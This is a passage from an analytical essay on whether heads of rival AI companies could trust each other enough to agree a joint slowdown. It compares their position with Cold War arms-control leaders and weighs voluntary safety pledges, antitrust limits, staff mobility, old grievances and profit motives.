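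So far the administration has relied mostly on persuasion. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the US government was considering giving the September accord legal force. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported that the accord's six signatories agreed on deadlines with a White House task force in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January, and a committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

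Ferguson, who is suspicious of antitrust exemptions, is a vice chair of the task force and so now helps run the government's talks with the companies. If these talks lead to binding rules, a company head's relationship with officials may matter more than any relationship with a rival.

### Half a dozen rivals

Nixon and Brezhnev each had one main counterpart, whereas an AI company has several, any of which could spoil an agreement by racing ahead. Suppose a company has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five will is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds that the earlier model requires even when verification is good. If the company's leader becomes close to one rival's leader and 99 per cent sure that this rival will hold back, the chance rises only to 65 per cent.

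Rivals can reach an agreement without those that are far behind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban without France or China, because neither was close to matching the superpowers. But AI companies that are only a few months apart cannot leave each other out.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make the problem harder. American founders have little personal contact with the leaders of these companies, and could not be sure that Beijing would let a Chinese company keep a promise to slow down. Amodei leaves this part of his plan to governments. ABC News quotes him arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. That argument would reassure an American company only if its lead over China were large enough to survive the slowdown.

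### Long tenures and mobile staff

Reagan and Gorbachev were in office together for less than four years. Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, except for a few days in 2023, and Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021. No law limits how long either can stay, so the leaders who agreed to a slowdown of a year or two might still be in charge when it ended. Gorbachev had to consider what later presidents would do with a ten-year deal. A company head can rely more on personal trust if the agreement is short, although a board can dismiss a founder much faster than voters can replace a president.

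Company heads have less control over their staff than heads of state do. A Soviet missile engineer could not resign and join an American manufacturer, but AI researchers often move between rivals, as Jacob Coxon did before he resigned from Anthropic. These researchers learn how each company treats its safety promises, and their friends at other companies may hear about it even if confidentiality agreements keep the details secret. A leader who breaks a promise to a rival therefore runs some risk of exposure, even if the two leaders never speak.

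Staff can also undermine a slowdown. Researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave a company that holds back for one that doesn't. An agreement between the companies not to recruit from each other would be legally risky, since the Justice Department has sued over such pacts. In 2023 it took OpenAI's employees less than a week to reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman, so he and his rivals know that an agreement between leaders needs their employees' support.

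### Former colleagues with grievances

Most Cold War leaders met as near strangers, but several heads of AI companies have known each other for years and have old quarrels. Amodei left OpenAI because he did not trust its leadership, and Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, later sued him. Ilya Sutskever wrote in a 2017 email, made public through Musk's lawsuit, that Musk and other OpenAI founders were worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

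Knowing a rival well should make a leader's judgment more accurate, but it also makes a bad opinion harder to change. In the earlier example of Anthropic's six-week delay, a rival who starts at 50 per cent confidence should rise to 75 per cent, but a former colleague who starts at 20 per cent should reach only 43 per cent. Gestures of goodwill therefore achieve less between former colleagues with a grievance than between strangers.

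### Profit and share price

A Cold War leader who misjudged a rival risked the country's survival. If a company head slows down while rivals continue, the most immediate losses are customers, revenue and investors. These losses are far less serious than a nuclear war, but they come quickly and are easy to measure. ABC News lists the profit motive and planned share offerings among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

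AI companies could also profit from restraint, as the companies in the no-hire pacts did. Training runs are expensive, and if companies all agreed to train less often, they could save money without losing ground to each other. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company's eagerness to agree is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than it would be if the company expected to lose money.

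Rivals have more reason to believe a public company's announcement that it has postponed a training run than a private assurance from its chief executive, because a public company that lies to investors about an important delay can face penalties under securities law. Anthropic now faces this risk, although its lawyers can still word a statement vaguely enough to avoid a firm commitment.

### How far the comparison holds

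The comparison with the Cold War is most convincing while governments do not intervene. Each company fears that its rivals will keep developing AI if it stops, none can force a rival to stop, and inspectors who could reassure them might also expose their secrets. Antitrust law makes the resemblance closer, because companies cannot ask a court to enforce an agreement to stop. In both cases, a few people can make most of the decisions. The Cold War cases would then be useful because they show what rivals can do when no higher authority will settle the matter.

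The comparison between founders and heads of state misleads partly because a rival's small lead may matter more to an AI company than it did to a superpower. A superpower that would still have enough missiles to retaliate after an attack could tolerate a rival with somewhat more, so a ceiling on missiles could leave both sides safe. An AI company has no similar deterrent. If AI helps to build its own successors, a small lead could grow until the other companies cannot catch up. The gain from cheating might then be so large that no amount of trust between founders could sustain an agreement.

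Nobody could impose rules on the superpowers, so they had to find a way to trust or check each other. Congress could impose rules on every American AI company, including those whose heads despise each other. People who use the Reykjavik summit as a model may put too much effort into getting Amodei and Altman to meet and too little into legislation.

The second objection is stronger because it does not depend on guesses about how fast a lead would grow. But it relies on a law that Congress could pass but has not, and it applies only within the United States. Heads of state would negotiate any agreement with China, and the Cold War cases would apply to them much more directly.
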